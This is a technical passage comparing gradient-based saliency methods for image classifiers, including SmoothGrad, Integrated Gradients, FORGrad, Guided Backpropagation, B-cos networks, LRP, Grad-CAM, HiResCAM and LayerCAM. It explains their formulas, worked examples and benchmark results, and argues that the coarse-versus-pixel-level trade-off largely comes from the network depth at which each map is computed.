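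With enough samples, SmoothGrad's average is the gradient of the class score averaged over noisy versions of the image, so it explains a slightly blurred version of the classifier. More noise makes the map cleaner but less specific to the network's behaviour near the original image. SmoothGrad averages gradients across noisy versions of the image, whereas a blur averages neighbouring pixels of the finished map. Rao and colleagues found that blurring Integrated Gradients maps generally improved localisation more than SmoothGrad did.

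SmoothGrad cannot remove a pattern that is the same in every noisy copy. When Herdt and colleagues averaged their maps over 20 noisy copies, the checkerboard still dominated maps from the unmodified networks.

SmoothGrad is also slow, because each sample needs its own pass through the network. Recent work tries to get the effect of averaging with fewer passes. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling only approximates the smoothed gradient and proposes a faster method, SmoothDiff. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) instead uses a formula to soften the network's hard on-off decisions, and finds that this can be combined with SmoothGrad.

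### The choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but along the path from the baseline to the photograph, and then multiplies each pixel's average by its difference from the baseline, $(x_i - x'_i)$. This factor is zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel therefore gets zero even if it belongs to the black cat that the network recognised. Among pixels with the same average gradient, one with brightness 1 gets ten times the value of one with brightness 0.1.

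No baseline is neutral for every photograph. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels. Many programs first subtract the average colour of the training images, so an all-zero baseline is a greyish image rather than a black one. The images along the path can also be unlike anything in the training set. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) raises this objection for weather data, where the intermediate states may be physically meaningless.

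Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the pixel values, so the photograph's own brightness pattern appears in the map. Even if the gradients were pure noise, the product would be a speckled picture in which the outlines of bright objects are visible. A recognisable outline is therefore weak evidence that the network used that outline.

### FORGrad: removing high frequencies

In *Gradient strikes back* (2023), the first version of the paper that introduced FORGrad, Muzellec, Andéol and colleagues measured speckle with Fourier analysis, which breaks a map down into waves of different frequencies, counted in cycles per image. A smooth blob consists mainly of low frequencies, while speckle and sharp edges need high ones. Across 1,000 photographs, gradient-based maps of ResNet-50 had substantial power at nearly all frequencies. Maps from methods that cover parts of the image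 and record the change in the score had most of their power at low frequencies.

To test whether the high frequencies matter to the network, Muzellec and colleagues filtered them out of the gradient and measured how accurately it still predicted the effect of small changes to the image. The error hardly grew. On ConvNeXt and ViT, replacing the gradient with zeros or shuffling its values gave errors about ten times as large as the strongest filter did.

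Muzellec and colleagues then replaced max-pooling and strided convolutions in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with average-pooling. In the original networks, the gradient's high-frequency content jumped at each layer that shrinks the grid and stayed fairly stable in ResNet-50's layers in between. Average-pooling clearly reduced it, though some artefacts remained. An untrained ResNet-50 had the same profile as the trained one, so the jumps come from the architecture. In VGG-16, max-pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency content than with a stride of 2, and increasing the stride to 4 made little further difference. They also found that the effect accumulates with depth.

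FORGrad (Fourier reparation of the gradient) removes all frequencies above a cut-off. For each network and method, Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness, measured as insertion minus deletion, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on 1,280 photographs.

| Method | No filter | Filter on finished map | Filter on gradient | Seconds per 100 images |
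|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 41 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – | – | 5 |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | – | 626 |

Without the filter, the plain gradient scores far below Grad-CAM, although its map has a thousand times as many values. The filter closes most of the gap. It brings Integrated Gradients level with Grad-CAM and raises Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad above it. RISE scores highest, and it works by hiding random parts of the image behind coarse masks, without computing gradients.

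A bias in the measure towards smooth maps probably doesn't explain the gains, since scattered random pixels scored no worse than smooth blobs. However, tuning the cut-off on the same measure gives the filtered maps a slight advantage.

For Integrated Gradients, filtering the gradient before multiplying by $(x - x')$ scores better than filtering after it (0.31 compared with 0.26). However, the multiplication then puts the photograph's own fine detail back into the map, so at least some of the map's sharpness comes from the photograph.

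The score of Integrated Gradients also depends heavily on the value that replaces deleted pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead of zeros, its score fell to 0.06 without the filter and 0.07 with it, while Grad-CAM stayed at 0.30. One likely reason is that Integrated Gradients usually starts from an all-zero baseline, and so specifically estimates the effect of replacing pixels with zeros. The filter still improved the plain gradient's score in this test, from 0.17 to 0.28.

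The benefit also varies between networks. On ViT, which has no pooling after the patches, the filter raised the plain gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10. On ConvNeXt, it raised the plain gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 but lowered Integrated Gradients' score from 0.11 to 0.07.

### How much finer than a CAM grid is the useful detail?

FORGrad's cut-off gives a rough answer, once its unit is clear. Muzellec and colleagues define the filter by a square mask in the frequency plane, centred on frequency zero:

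$$K^{\sigma}_{ij} = \mathbf{1}\big[|i - W/2| \le \sigma\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[|j - H/2| \le \sigma\big]$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image. By this formula, $\sigma$ is half the width of the mask, and the filter keeps frequencies up to $\sigma$ cycles per image in each direction. For a 224-pixel image, any $\sigma$ of 112 or more would keep every frequency. But Muzellec and colleagues treat 224 as the unfiltered case, which would fit better if $\sigma$ were the full width of the mask. DEEL's *FORGrad*, the documentation for a software version of the filter, also gives a range up to the image width, but this doesn't settle whether $\sigma$ is half the mask's width or all of it. It recommends about 15 for ImageNet photographs.

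If 15 is half the filter's width, the filter keeps 31×31 frequencies, as much detail as a 31×31 grid can hold, with cells about 7 pixels apart. If 15 is the full width, it keeps 15×15 frequencies, equivalent to cells about 15 pixels apart.

| Map of a 224-pixel image | Equivalent grid | Spacing (pixels) | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM-style map, ResNet-50 | 7×7 | 32 | 49 |
| CAM-style map, VGG-16 | 14×14 | 16 | 196 |
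| Filtered gradient, 15 as full width | 15×15 | 15 | 225 |
| Filtered gradient, 15 as half width | 31×31 | 7 | 961 |
| Unfiltered gradient | 224×224 | 1 | 50,176 |

By this estimate, the useful detail in a gradient map is about two to four times as fine in each direction as ResNet-50's CAM grid, and about one to two times as fine as VGG-16's 14×14 grid. At least 98% of the values in the unfiltered map do not improve the score.

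The cut-off of 15 maximises an average over many photographs, so it could remove meaningful detail from a photograph in which the evidence is only a few pixels wide. Muzellec and colleagues expect the best value to depend strongly on the dataset and suggest that separate values for each image might be better. Insertion and deletion are also not very sensitive to the finest details.

### Is it really noise?

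Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the high frequencies in gradient maps are a real property of the network. In their account, ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so a grainy gradient is accurate. A smoothed map would then explain a smoother substitute for the network.

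To test the role of ReLU, they trained networks that differed only in using smoother versions of it. The smoother the function, the lower the average frequency in the gradient maps, on four datasets and with ten random starts for each. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the unfiltered maps from one such network had about half the average frequency of those from the ReLU network (0.202 against 0.390 on their scale). Pooling and strides therefore cannot be the sole cause of grainy gradients.

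They measure unfaithfulness by how far a method's average frequency is from that of the plain gradient. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the largest gap, 0.130, compared with 0.017 for SmoothGrad and 0.010 for Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so this measure can't test whether the plain gradient is a good explanation, and it counts every form of smoothing as a loss.

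The disagreement is partly about what a map should show. A strided network really is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, so the checkerboard correctly describes its derivative. But the checkerboard is similar for every photograph and present before training, so it is useless for explaining why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat. Shattered gradients are a harder case because they depend on both the photograph and training. Their fine structure matters when checking whether invisible changes to the image could alter the classification, but averaging the gradient over small changes is more informative for finding the visible parts that support the class.

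Frequency alone is also not enough to distinguish noise from sharp outlines. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a higher average frequency for Guided Backpropagation than for the plain gradient on ResNet-50 (0.294 against 0.263), although Guided Backpropagation maps look much cleaner to most people.

### Does Guided Backpropagation redraw the photograph?

The clean lines of a Guided Backpropagation map may come from the photograph rather than the network's decision. The main evidence is the randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and recomputes the map after each step. A map that explains what the network has learned should change. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation maps stayed largely the same until the randomisation reached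 the lower layers. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the test with the FORGrad filter and found that the same methods passed.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be a small patch of the photograph and let the first layer have many random filters $w_k$ with normally distributed weights. In the last step back to the pixels, Guided Backpropagation adds up the filters that were active, each multiplied by its slope $g_k$ if that slope is positive:

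$$R = \sum_k \mathbf{1}[w_k \cdot x > 0]\,\max(g_k, 0)\; w_k$$

A filter is active if it points in roughly the same direction as the patch. The average of all active filters is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,w \mid w \cdot x > 0\,] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

which is a rescaled copy of the patch. If the slopes are unrelated to the filters, $R$ is therefore close to a copy of the patch too, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. The plain gradient includes negative slopes as well, and these cancel the positive ones on average, so no copy appears. Nie, Zhang and Patel published an argument of this kind in 2018. It also fits the observation by Selvaraju and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph look nearly identical.

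The calculation assumes random filters and unrelated slopes. A trained network has neither, and its slopes could select the edges that matter for the class. The theory shows that a sharp map can arise without any learned evidence, but not how much of a particular map arises this way.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) raises concerns about noise in the randomisation test and about the similarity measures the test relies on. A noisy map can pass just because its noise changes with each randomisation, which gives the plain gradient an advantage. The paper proposes one version of the test that averages out noise and another that avoids comparing maps directly. A more general objection is that a network with random upper layers still has trained lower layers that detect edges. If the original network used those edges, the map should still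 show some of them.

The best evidence for Guided Backpropagation is that its faithfulness score on ResNet-50 matches Grad-CAM's. But ImageNet photographs typically show one prominent object, so a drawing of the strongest edges might also score well. Without such a drawing as a control, we can't tell from the score whether the lines in the map reflect the network's decision. The more serious problem is that the method produces nearly identical maps for different classes, so it is hardly class-discriminative.

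### Networks trained for clean pixel-level maps

Researchers can also train a network to have cleaner gradients, rather than repairing the map afterwards. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that networks with adversarial training, which learn from images altered to mislead them, often have sharper and sparser gradients. The paper combines this training with smoothing of the feature maps inside the network. Adversarial training can lower accuracy considerably. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Herdt and colleagues tested reached 57.9% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the standard one.

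B-cos networks go further and change the basic operation of the network. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, start from the weighted sum that an ordinary filter computes. They scale the weights to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and multiply the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^{\top} x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

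For $B = 1$, a B-cos filter computes an ordinary weighted sum with scaled weights. For $B = 2$, suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. An input of (5, 0) has the same length but points in the same direction as the weights, so the output is 5. For a given input length, the filter produces its largest output only if its weights match the pattern in the input. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

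This also makes the network's calculation easy to summarise. For a given image, the cosine factor is just a number that rescales the weights, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrices of all layers combine into one:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

Multiplying a class's row of $W(x)$ by the image, pixel by pixel, shows how much each pixel contributes to the class score. The contributions add up exactly to the score before any fixed offset, and there is no baseline to choose. Böhle and colleagues point out that ordinary ReLU networks without bias terms also have such a matrix, but theirs is hard to interpret. An exact summary is therefore not enough to produce the cleaner maps, which come from the pressure on the weights during training.

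In the 2022 version, Böhle and colleagues removed ReLU, max-pooling and batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers). This eliminated two of the sources of noise described above, the ReLU's on-off switching and the max-pool's selection of the largest input. Some milder switching remains, because each unit takes the larger of two B-cos outputs. They also gave each pixel six colour values instead of three, adding $1 - r$, $1 - g$ and $1 - b$. A black pixel is then no longer all zeros and can contribute to the score, which avoids the problem that Integrated Gradients has with a black baseline.

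In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) added versions of normalisation and attention suited to B-cos networks. They converted ResNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs and other networks with little change in accuracy, and the strongest models exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet. They report that B-cos maps outperformed other explanation methods on all the networks they tested.

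The exact sum is a better guarantee of faithfulness than any score in the FORGrad table, because it follows from how the network computes its output. It doesn't guarantee that every pixel's contribution is meaningful on its own, since different breakdowns can have the same total. A B-cos map also explains only the B-cos network, so someone who needs to know why an existing ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph still has to use that model's gradients.

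## Coarse and pixel-level maps compared at the same depth

The usual view, as Selvaraju and colleagues put it, is that pixel-level gradient maps show fine detail but hardly distinguish between classes, while coarse Grad-CAM maps distinguish between classes but lack detail.

Their box test on VGG-16 seemed to confirm that Grad-CAM finds objects more reliably than backpropagated gradients, with an error of 56.51% compared with 61.12%. Both figures include the 30.38% of photographs that VGG-16 misclassified, which count as errors however good the box is. Among the correctly classified photographs, the box was wrong about 38% of the time for Grad-CAM and 44% for gradients.

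Simonyan and colleagues made the gradient boxes by first turning the speckle into regions with GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background by colour. The boxes therefore depended partly on the photograph's colours, and unprocessed gradients might have done worse.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared maps with the effect of covering patches of the image. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Both values are low, and the comparison may favour Grad-CAM because covering whole patches produces a coarse reference map.

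### Two different parts of the network

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, objected that such comparisons are unfair because the methods explain different amounts of the network. They split the classifier into two parts:

$$f_{\text{full}}(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

The explanation method treats $f_{\text{pre}}$ as preprocessing and explains only $f_{\text{explain}}$, which maps the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ to the score. For a pixel-level map, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing and $f_{\text{explain}}$ is the whole network. For Grad-CAM on VGG19, $f_{\text{pre}}$ contains all 16 convolutional layers, leaving one max-pool and three fully connected layers to explain. On ResNet-152, only global average pooling and one linear layer are left.

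Grad-CAM's task is therefore much easier. The convolutional layers have already detected the dog's head and placed it in a cell, so Grad-CAM only has to identify which channels contribute to the "dog" score.

Most methods can run at any layer, so a fairer test would be to compare them at the same one. Integrated Gradients, for example, can follow the straight line from all-zero feature maps to the real ones, which gives one value per cell instead of one per pixel.

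### The experiment

Rao and colleagues used VGG11 and ResNet-18 in the first version of their study. The extended version concentrated on VGG19 and ResNet-152 but tested seven networks in all, adding ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. They compared twelve methods at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, and also evaluated them at all the layers in between.

Rao and colleagues' main test was the grid pointing game. Each 448-pixel image combined four confidently classified photographs. They computed 2,000 maps per method and enlarged those from inner layers with bilinear interpolation.

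### Near agreement at the last layer

Integrated Gradients localised poorly at the input, where its positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the right quadrant as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM, as did Input × Gradient, a simpler method that multiplies each value by its gradient.

For five of the seven networks, this agreement follows from algebra. In the ResNets, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, global average pooling and one linear layer follow the last feature maps, so the gradient in every cell of channel $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$. Input × Gradient, added up over the channels, gives

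$$\sum_k A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

which is the CAM map divided by $Z$, and Grad-CAM before its ReLU. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same result because the gradient is constant along the whole path. The pointing game ignores negative values anyway, so the methods can differ only through details such as whether the ReLU comes before or after the enlargement.

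The plain gradient fails here because, by the same algebra, it is identical in every cell. Its map is therefore uniform and scores exactly 0.25.

The agreement can therefore be tested only on the two VGG networks, whose fully connected layers make the score a non-linear function of the feature maps. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient, Grad-CAM and occlusion (covering patches and recording the change in the score) still performed similarly at the last layer. The four methods' scores also correlated strongly from grid to grid.

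### Moving towards the input

Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient lost accuracy steadily from the last layer towards the input in all seven networks, but Grad-CAM was poor almost everywhere except near the last layer. At the input of VGG19, Grad-CAM and most related methods had lower median scores than a uniform map.

Grad-CAM's formula makes this failure unavoidable at the pixels. The only channels there are red, green and blue, so the map is

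$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_R R + \alpha_G G + \alpha_B B)$$

with three weights for the whole picture. This is a tinted copy of the photograph. It can favour red areas over blue ones, but it can't favour one red object over another. Early layers have more channels, but these respond to edges and textures that occur in all four photographs. A single weight per channel works only if the channel itself is specific to the class.

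### DiFull: disconnecting parts of the picture

In DiFull, the stricter setting, only one of the four photographs can affect each class score. Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. Only one of the two affects the score being studied, so a faithful map must leave the other blank.

Grad-CAM marked both. To see why, suppose that each quadrant is a single cell and that one channel has the value 3 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the others. The score depends only on the top-left cell, with a slope of 1:

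$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM averages the slopes to 0.25 and multiplies the whole channel by that weight, which gives 0.75 in both corners and a localisation score of 0.5. Multiplying each cell by its own slope gives 3 in the top-left corner and 0 elsewhere, for a score of 1.

HiResCAM multiplies activations and gradients cell by cell. Draelos and Carin (2020) observed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that averaging the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, often makes the highlighted areas larger and smoother than the evidence warrants. HiResCAM uses the same product at the last layer that Input × Gradient uses at the input, so the "coarse" method and the "pixel-level" method are the same calculation at different depths.

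Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient scored almost perfectly on DiFull at every layer. They would do so even on a network with random weights, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is always zero. Rao and colleagues therefore treat DiFull as a coarse sanity check that a good method must pass.

In ResNet, the cells' weights are unequal only because of DiFull's separate classification steps, so Grad-CAM's failure matters less there than in VGG. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a masked VGG-16 that showed the same fault. They also analysed a small network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights. They proved that if half of its cells are disconnected and it has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is still positive in every disconnected cell whose image patch isn't completely black.

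A milder variant, DiPart, lets the backbone process the whole picture, so receptive fields can cross the borders between photographs. The receptive fields at VGG19's last convolutional layer are 252 pixels wide by the recursion given earlier, which makes them wider than a photograph. Yet the gradient-based maps spread only into a narrow strip along the border, and the results were close to those of DiFull. This fits the finding that a cell depends mainly on the pixels near the centre of its receptive field.

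### Blurring the pixel-level map

Integrated Gradients finds the right quadrant at the last layer but not at the input. To test whether the information has disappeared at the input or is hidden in the speckle, Rao and colleagues blurred the finished pixel-level maps with Gaussian kernels (grids of weights that decrease from the centre). The kernels had various widths $K$, with a standard deviation of $K/4$.

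On VGG19, wider kernels gave better localisation. With a kernel 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients at the input beat Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though Integrated Gradients explains the whole network.

Part of the gain comes from how the pointing game treats negative values. Suppose the correct quadrant has four pixels with the values 3, −1, 3 and −1, and another has 2, −2, 2 and −2. The game drops the negative values and adds up the rest, so the correct quadrant gets 6 out of 10. If a blur first averages the values within each quadrant, the correct one has 1 everywhere and the other has 0, and the score is perfect. The blur adds no information, because the unblurred map already contains the sum of the signed values in each quadrant. Integrated Gradients is complete, so this sum is the quadrant's share of the change in the model's output.

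The blurred maps also did well and badly on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table shows the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's localisation scores at the last layer and those of the two pixel-level methods at the input.

| Kernel width (pixels) | Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | Integrated Gradients, ResNet-152 | Input × Gradient, VGG19 | Input × Gradient, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no blur | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
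| 17 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The often-quoted rise in correlation from 0.30 to 0.78 is for the 129-pixel kernel on VGG19. With the 257-pixel kernel that beat Grad-CAM, the correlation is 0.72, and on ResNet-152 it never exceeds 0.48. Each map contributes only one score to these correlations, so they don't show that the maps agree in detail. The scores may correlate because both methods fail on the grids where the network itself responds to the wrong photograph.

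The blur also removes the fine detail that pixel-level maps are meant to provide. A 257-pixel kernel has a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, and two equally strong points blurred this much merge into one peak unless they are more than about 128 pixels apart. Grad-CAM on VGG19 has cells 16 pixels apart and can show two peaks 32 pixels apart. The blurred map is therefore about four times as coarse as the Grad-CAM map, even though it beat it.

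The pointing game can't penalise this, because it only tests whether the map points to the right quadrant, which is 224 pixels wide. The experiment is good evidence that the pixel-level map shows roughly where the evidence is, but it doesn't test whether the finer structure means anything.

Even at this scale, the blur makes localisation slightly worse. If the positive values filled one quadrant evenly, the 257-pixel kernel would put about a fifth of the remaining total into the other quadrants. Rao and colleagues observed only a slight drop on DiFull, probably because most objects are near the middle of their photographs.

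### The effect of batch normalisation

On ResNets, blurring improved Integrated Gradients but hardly helped Input × Gradient. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which recentres the values between layers around zero. The standard VGG19 lacks batch normalisation. When they tested a VGG19 that has it, blurring did not systematically improve Input × Gradient either.

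They argue that this happens because recentring makes the sign of a layer's inputs nearly arbitrary and moves much of the evidence into the biases, the constants that each layer adds. Input × Gradient ignores biases. For example, if a pixel has value $x = 2$ and the score is $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, the score and the slope are both 1. Input × Gradient therefore assigns the pixel 2 · 1 = 2, twice the score. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 assigns it $f(2) - f(0) = 1$, which is correct.

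Blurring can recover a regional total only if the values add up to something meaningful. Integrated Gradients is therefore the safer of the two for networks with batch normalisation, which include most ResNets.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

One pixel-level method localised well at every depth without any blur. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule gives each of its inputs a share in proportion to its contribution, which is its value $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ij}$:

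$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The z⁺-rule uses only positive contributions, and the γ-rule lies between the two, multiplying positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and three inputs that contribute 6, 2 and −6.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
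| Basic rule | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.25 | −3 |
| z⁺-rule | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 2. With the basic rule, contributions that nearly cancel turn into large values of opposite sign, and over many layers this produces speckle. The z⁺-rule prevents the speckle by discarding the negative contributions.

Rao and colleagues got their best results with the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers and a special rule for the pixels. When they replaced the z⁺-rule with the γ-rule, localisation was poor up to γ = 0.01, especially at the input, and good at higher values.

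They explain that if only positive contributions count in the convolutional layers, the signs of the values at the last layer carry through to the pixels. Where the positive values end up at the input then depends largely on where they were at the last layer. LRP's good localisation at the input therefore comes partly from the coarse map. Counting only positive contributions also means that the result leaves out evidence against a feature in the earlier layers.

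LRP can also give different maps for networks that compute exactly the same function. Rao and colleagues showed this on DiFull by inserting a layer with two extra neurons. One sums everything in the disconnected quadrants and the other computes the negative of that sum, so they cancel. If the connected quadrant contributes 3 and the extra neurons contribute 50 and −50, the score is still 3. But the z⁺-rule drops the −50 and sends 50/53, or 94%, of the relevance to quadrants that have no influence. The network is contrived, but it shows that LRP's good result on DiFull doesn't guarantee that its maps are faithful.

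In the randomisation test in *Playing the network backward*, ε-rule maps still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the original maps after the researchers randomised the weights of all convolutional and linear layers in VGG-16. The correlation was 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and close to zero for Grad-CAM and the plain gradient.

### Methods or depths?

A quadrant is a very large target, so the pattern might not hold for the outlines of real objects. *Playing the network backward* compares methods on 565 ImageNet photographs with exact object masks. Each method is used at its usual depth, which is the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM and the pixels for the others. The table gives the share of each map that lies inside the object and the share of photographs in which the map's peak falls inside it.

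| Method | VGG-16, share inside | VGG-16, peak inside | ResNet-50, share inside | ResNet-50, peak inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| LRP (ε-rule for VGG-16, γ-rule for ResNet-50) | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On VGG-16, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM place almost the same share of their maps on the object. On ResNet-50, where many more layers separate the pixels from the last feature maps, Grad-CAM places a much larger share there than Integrated Gradients does. This is consistent with depth causing the difference, but the two networks also differ in batch normalisation and in their final layers. LRP does at least as well as Grad-CAM in three of the four columns, but the researchers chose its settings for good localisation on a separate set of 50 photographs,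 whereas Grad-CAM has no settings to tune.

Depth also affects how stable a map is. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, added slight noise to each image 100 times and checked which pixels reliably stayed among the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked. On ResNet-18, almost no pixels passed for Integrated Gradients at the input, while methods were generally more stable at the last layer. A stable map can still be uninformative, since the plain gradient was among the most stable methods at the last layer only because its map is nearly constant there. But Grad-CAM at the last layer was stable and also localised almost perfectly when they kept only the top 10% of pixels. At the input, CAM-style methods localised worse than chance on all the networks tested. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16 they also did poorly at the last layer,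 so the advantage of late layers may not carry over from convolutional networks.

Most of the familiar trade-off between coarse and pixel-level maps therefore comes from computing them at different depths. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are the same method at the last layer, so all the differences between their usual maps come from explaining the layers before it. In those earlier layers, Integrated Gradients keeps the rough location but obscures it with speckle, and LRP preserves it by ignoring negative contributions. Grad-CAM loses it because it gives each channel a single weight, which can't distinguish the places where an early feature matters from those where it doesn't.

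## Finer maps from earlier layers

ResNet-50 computes grids of 56×56, 28×28 and 14×14 cells before its final 7×7 grid. Without any change to the network, a CAM-style map on the 28×28 grid would have 16 times as many cells as the usual map, and one on the 56×56 grid would have 64 times as many. *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion* (2019) reports that in a ResNet-101, the map from an early layer typically follows edges well but also marks irrelevant areas, while the map from a late layer is blurred but in the right place.

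### Why Grad-CAM fails at early layers

Grad-CAM's single weight per channel works if the channel means the same thing everywhere in the image. A late channel that responds to cat faces supports "cat" wherever it is active. But an early channel that responds to vertical edges may be active on both the cat's ear and the fence behind it, and Grad-CAM applies the same weight to both, even though only the ear is evidence for "cat".

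Suppose an edge channel has a 2×3 grid, with the cat on the left and the fence on the right:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 5 \\ 2 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3 & -0.3 \\ 0.6 & 0 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The slopes differ because later layers combine each edge with its surroundings. Next to whiskers, an edge helps to activate a filter for cat faces. Next to other fence posts, it helps to activate filters that count against "cat". The average slope is 0.2, so the Grad-CAM map is

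$$0.2A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 1.0 \\ 0.4 & 0 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fence is brighter than the cat, although its edges lower the cat score.

### A separate weight for each position

The obvious remedy is to skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies every cell by its own slope:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives 3.6 and 1.2 on the cat and −1.5 in both fence cells, so a ReLU leaves only the cat.

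LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *LayerCAM* (2021), does almost the same but sets negative slopes to zero first:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)\, A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The inner ReLU matters when a cell contains evidence both for and against the class. If a second channel contributes 1.8 in the top fence cell, HiResCAM gives that cell −1.5 + 1.8 = 0.3 and LayerCAM gives it 1.8. (The outer ReLU usually has no effect, because feature maps taken after a ReLU have no negative values.)

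At the last layer of a ResNet, weighting each cell separately makes no difference, because global average pooling followed by a linear layer gives the class score the same gradient at every cell of a channel. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM therefore both produce the CAM map. LayerCAM produces a similar map, but it drops every channel whose weight for the class is negative. For the 2×2 cat map at the beginning, with weights of 2 and −1, LayerCAM gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while Grad-CAM gives 1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0. The methods differ greatly only at earlier layers, or in networks such as VGG that end in fully connected layers.

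HiResCAM's guarantee also applies only to the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which cells raise the class score when it runs on that layer and a single linear layer follows. They know of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for an arbitrary layer or architecture. Applied to the input pixels, HiResCAM is identical to Input × Gradient, which gives speckled maps, so maps from intermediate layers can be expected to have some speckle too. HiResCAM stands for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping, but on the last layer its grid is as coarse as Grad-CAM's.

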